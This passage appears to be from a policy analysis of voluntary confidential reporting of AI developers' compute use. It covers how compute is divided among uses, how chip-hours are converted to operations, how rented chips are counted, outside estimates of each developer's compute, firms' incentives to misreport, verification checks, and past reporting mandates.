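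The two approaches can coexist if developers must report the facts whenever outsiders are harmed, while the law protects their near-miss reports and their analysis of causes. If a firm investigating a near miss discovered that its agent had reached an outside system, it would have to report that fact to the authorities, but its analysis would stay with the aggregator. If Michael's process instead sends near-miss reports to the officials who decide whether to take action against a company, developers will have good reason to report only the incidents they expect someone else to discover.

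## Reporting AI compute

Developers have several new channels for reporting incidents. For compute, the proposal closest to a confidential scheme comes from Chan and colleagues. Of their 14 ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research, they named four as promising candidates for the confidential reporting they want governments to set up:

- how a company divides its compute among activities;
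- its capital share, meaning the percentage of research and development (R&D) spending that goes on compute;
- how far AI systems influence high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run;
- subversion incidents.

Of these, compute is the easiest to combine across firms, because chip time can be added up. Capital share is a little harder, because an aggregator needs the dollar amounts as well as the percentages. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, about $8 billion of it on compute, which is a capital share of about 42%. If a smaller firm spent $3 billion of its $4 billion R&D budget on compute, or 75%, the combined share would be 11/23, or 48%, rather than the average of 42% and 75%. The use of AI in decisions is harder still to combine, because the data would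 come from surveys of staff, who may disagree about how much an AI system's advice mattered.

Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive and note that many leading developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. IFP, a US think tank, wants companies to publish how they divide their compute. It argues that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy, but it does not want the law to require publication. That leaves the decision to the companies that stopped publishing. They would give up less secrecy under a confidential scheme, so they are more likely to share the figures that way, though the public would learn less from each one.

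### Seven uses of compute

Chan and colleagues list seven uses. Each has a boundary that two honest firms could draw differently.

| Use | What it covers | A job that is hard to place |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A model's first long run through a huge body of data | A small trial of the settings for that run |
| Mid-training | Further training on selected data | The last weeks of a long pre-training run, when the data change |
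| Post-training | Training to follow instructions and finish tasks | Running the model to produce practice answers |
| Evaluation | Tests of what a model can do | A test whose results become training data |
| Experimentation | Trial runs and other research | An experiment that works so well that the firm releases the model |
| Internal use | The firm's own staff and agents running its models | An agent that repairs the customer website |
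| External service | Running models for customers | A free trial that the firm offers to collect data |

Internal use is the main figure to watch, because a developer will probably spend more of its compute on running AI agents if they take over more of its research. Comparing internal use with external service helps to separate this automation from ordinary growth. Suppose a firm uses 10 million chip-hours internally and 80 million for customers. If both double in a year, the firm has probably just grown. If internal use rises to 40 million while customer use stays at 80 million, its staff are relying on AI much more.

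The comparison can still mislead. A more efficient model does the same research with less compute, so internal use could fall while automation increases. Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded its compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a developer in that position moved chips from its researchers to its customers, internal use would fall even if AI remained just as useful for research.

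Classification could distort the figures even more. In one common kind of post-training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts means running the model, just as answering an engineer's question does. A firm with 200 million chip-hours in a quarter, of which staff and agents use 40 million and these attempts use 50 million, could report internal use of 20% or 45%, depending on how it classified the attempts. The simplest rule is to classify a job by what its output is for, which would make the attempts part of post-training.

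Agents cause a similar problem when they launch experiments. Running the agent counts as internal use, but the experiment counts as experimentation and may take a thousand times as much compute. A table with only Chan and colleagues' seven rows could miss most of the change. IFP suggests comparing the compute used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments. An aggregator could collect that as a separate line under experimentation.

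Firms will need software to label their computing jobs, since staff won't label every one by hand. Chan and colleagues suggest one program that tags jobs as staff submit them to the chips, and another that tags the logs of internal agents and chats. If each firm built its own software, differences between their reports might come from the software. To check for this, the aggregator could send all members the same few hundred invented job descriptions each year and compare the labels they return.

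### From chips to operations

A chip's speed is the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it can perform in a second. Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers, a compact format, and takes 1,979 trillion a second as the speed of one H100. It converts other chips by dividing their advertised speed by that figure. Here is an invented fleet, with conversion rates from Epoch AI:

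| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1.000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, a newer model | 20,000 | 2.530 | 50,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 75,000 | 0.656 | 49,200 |
| Total | 195,000 | | 199,800 |

A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours, or about 7.8 million seconds. The fleet, rounded to 200,000 H100-equivalents, therefore has 432 million H100-equivalent hours. Turning those into operations requires the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum that they actually achieve. At an assumed 30%, the quarter's output is

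200,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 0.30 = 9.2 × 10^26 operations

At 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^27 operations, a third more from the same chips. The total also depends on the number format, because an H100 is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Firms with identical fleets would report different amounts of compute if they estimated utilisation or number format differently, so chip-hours are the better unit for a quarterly return. Operations are still useful for a single training run, where the developer can calculate them from the size of the model and the amount of data.

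### Who counts a rented chip

An aggregator could count the same chips more than once if both their owners and the developers who rent them report. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google both rents chips out and uses them in its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 units, of which its laboratory uses 400, a developer rents 350 and customers outside the scheme rent 250. If the cloud company reports what it owns and the developer reports what it uses, the total will be 1,350, because the developer's 350 units are counted twice. A chip could be counted three times if its owner rented it to a cloud company that rented it to a developer, and all three reported it.

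The scheme can avoid this by counting each hour once, for the firm that decides which job runs. Here the laboratory would report 400 and the developer 350. The cloud company would also tell the aggregator how much it had rented to each member. The aggregator would use those amounts to check the developer's figure, without adding them to the total. Counting hours also divides the use of chips that change hands during a quarter between the old and new tenants, whereas a count on the last day would assign those chips entirely to the new tenant.

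Models that a cloud company runs for its own customers need a separate rule. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts and says this choice could change its estimates by 10–25%. An aggregator should treat both arrangements alike. The cloud company should report the chips that run these models on a separate line, because the developer may be unable to move them to research.

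### What outsiders can already estimate

Epoch AI uses company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the total. Google has about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies together have just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

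Ownership does not show who uses the chips, so Epoch AI estimates that separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
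| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, divides the power among them and converts the result. A second method, based on reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million, which is close to the first result. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000.

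The DeepMind estimate is much rougher. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, but Epoch AI had to estimate how much of each half went to DeepMind, which it says involved "significant guesswork". DeepMind's share of Google's working chips could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Meta does not publish its split either, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about it "pretty rough".

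Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives investors more detail. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and internal use, up from about half a year earlier. People tracking automation can't tell from this rise whether Anthropic's agents were doing more research or its researchers were training bigger models. The company says all its workloads share a single compute resource, but doesn't explain how it divides the cost among them.

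Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are even harder to interpret. Forlini puts them at up to $567 billion (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the same filing and got about $800 billion. An amended filing in November put all purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). These totals probably count different things, and none of them measures how many chips Anthropic will be running in a given quarter.

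Confidential reports would therefore add the most information about how compute is used. They would separate internal use from training, which neither the prospectus nor Epoch AI's estimates do. They could also show how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI laboratories. The data would also be available sooner. Epoch AI published its figures for December 2025 in September 2026. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and if developers were still growing at that pace, Epoch AI's figures were badly out of date by the time they were published.

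### Why a firm might shade its figures

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. IFP suggests that officials set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and encourage firms that cross one to move resources elsewhere. Under such a policy, a firm near a threshold could stay below it without reallocating any chips, by relabelling some of its automated research as something else.

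Firms also have a reason to understate their compute if they doubt that the aggregator will keep their figures secret from rivals. A company that obtained chips in breach of US export controls has a stronger reason, because reporting the chips would mean admitting the breach. The number of such chips may be significant. Epoch AI cites an estimate, which it calls very uncertain, that over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

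Firms also have a reason to exaggerate their compute to investors, because a large fleet can look like a lead over competitors. OpenAI sent its investors a memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI uses the figure but allows for bias, since OpenAI was describing a competitor. Confidentiality removes most of the reason to exaggerate, because investors never see what a member reports. It does less to discourage understatement, since officials can respond to the industry's total without knowing what any one firm reported.

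### Checks on how much, and on what for

Four kinds of outside record limit how far a firm could misstate its total compute.

Chip sales put an upper limit on the industry's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But chips take months to install, so a firm could truthfully report far fewer working chips than it had bought. Epoch AI's central estimates are that only 69% of the chips Google owned and 74% of those Meta owned were running at the end of 2025.

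An outsider can learn more about one firm from its power use. By Epoch AI's figures for each type of chip, the computers in the invented fleet of 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about 252 megawatts. An outsider might know only that the data centres can draw 320 megawatts, some of which goes to cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI allows for data centres that need between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much power as their computers, so the computers could be getting between 188 and 291 megawatts. At this fleet's efficiency, that is enough for 149,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents. A report of 100,000 would look false, but one of 160,000 would look plausible even though it left out a fifth of the fleet.

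Cloud bills are more exact if the aggregator can see the invoices. Without them, reported spending can conflict with other records even when nobody has lied. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its having three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper or used more power for the same work. Suppliers' accounts can also help, but they have gaps. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.

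Satellite images and building permits show where data centres are and when they are likely to open. They are most useful when one developer uses a whole site. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, at a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. An Anthropic return for the quarter the estimate covers would have had to account for most of those chips. If a site has several tenants, an image doesn't show which tenant uses which building.

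All this evidence concerns how much compute a firm has, and evidence about how the firm uses it is far weaker. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or running research agents, and the supplier's invoice is probably the same. Revenue roughly indicates how much compute goes to serving customers, and a released model roughly indicates how much went into its final training run. But Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute budget in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research, most of which outsiders never see.

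If a firm reported 30 million hours of "internal use" as "experimentation", its chips, power use and bills would stay the same, so only an audit of its computing jobs could detect the change. IFP wants the government and industry to develop technology that could verify what chips are doing, and to build a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. Until such technology works, the published split between uses will be less trustworthy than the total.

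### When governments required compute reports

The US government briefly tried compulsory reporting. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

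The hypothetical fleet could train a model that reaches the main threshold in about ten days. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second at one site, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. A company with 50,000 H100s at one site could therefore have had to report if the rule counted 8-bit operations, but would have had only about half the chips needed if it counted 16-bit operations.

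In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation shows that a new president can immediately end a reporting scheme that rests on an executive order. The order did not test voluntary reporting, because it made reporting mandatory, and it did not require companies to report how they divided their chips among the seven uses.

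The European Union's AI Act still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The invented fleet would reach that total in about a day. The duty covers only the training of each individual model, so it would not reveal that a developer had tripled the compute its research agents used. Developers must also record a model's training compute and energy use, and give the record to the EU's AI Office on request.

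An energy survey would be less intrusive, but US officials have had trouble with those too. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, which compiles the country's energy statistics, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. A survey of AI data centres that followed the normal procedure might survive a lawsuit, but it would only give another check on total capacity.

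IFP found in August 2026 that companies were not required to disclose the vast majority of the information it wanted about automated research, including how they divide their compute. Companies voluntarily published little or none of it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department. IFP describes these reports as summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and they would not have to include chip-hours.

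### A quarterly release

A voluntary scheme for compute could start with these rules:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that control at least 100,000 H100-equivalents on average over the quarter |
| Unit | H100-equivalent hours, from a conversion table that the aggregator publishes and keeps fixed for a year |
| Uses | The seven categories, plus a line for experiments that AI systems designed |
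| Rented chips | The firm that chooses the jobs counts the hours; cloud companies list their rentals separately |
| Money | R&D compute costs and total R&D spending, once a year |
| Checks | Chip counts, invoices and power every quarter; an auditor's sample of jobs every year |
| Release after four months | Total hours, and how they divide among training and research, internal use and external service |
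| Release after a year | All seven categories and the industry's capital share, where safe |
| Coverage | A list of members, with any estimate for non-members shown separately, as World Semiconductor Trade Statistics does for chip sales |

A four-month delay is a compromise between secrecy and usefulness. If compute quadrupled every year, a four-month-old total would be 37% below the current one.

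The weakest point is the small number of large contributors. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI has 28% and DeepMind 26%. With p set at 15, that total would easily pass the p% rule, though both shares exceed the 25% limit in the old US antitrust guidance. The total would no longer be safe if DeepMind could estimate the combined compute of the three smaller developers to within about 9%, because it could then work out OpenAI's figure to within 15%. Outside estimates are not that good yet, but prospectuses like Anthropic's will improve them.

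The total for internal use is more likely to become unsafe to publish, because one developer may automate its research before the others. Suppose five firms each use 10 units internally. The total of 50 is safe to publish. If Firm A's agents then take over most of its experiments, its internal use might rise to 210 units while the other firms stay at 10. The total of 250 is unsafe, because Firm B can subtract its own 10 and conclude that A used at most 240. Under its own rules, the aggregator would have to withhold the figure in the quarter when policymakers most needed it. Regular readers would also notice the missing figure and guess that one firm had pulled ahead.

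Members could agree in advance that the aggregator will replace an unsafe total with a broad range, such as "more than 200 units". Policymakers and competitors would then learn that internal use had at least quadrupled, and competitors could probably guess which firm was responsible. The firm that expected to automate first would therefore have the most reason to refuse.
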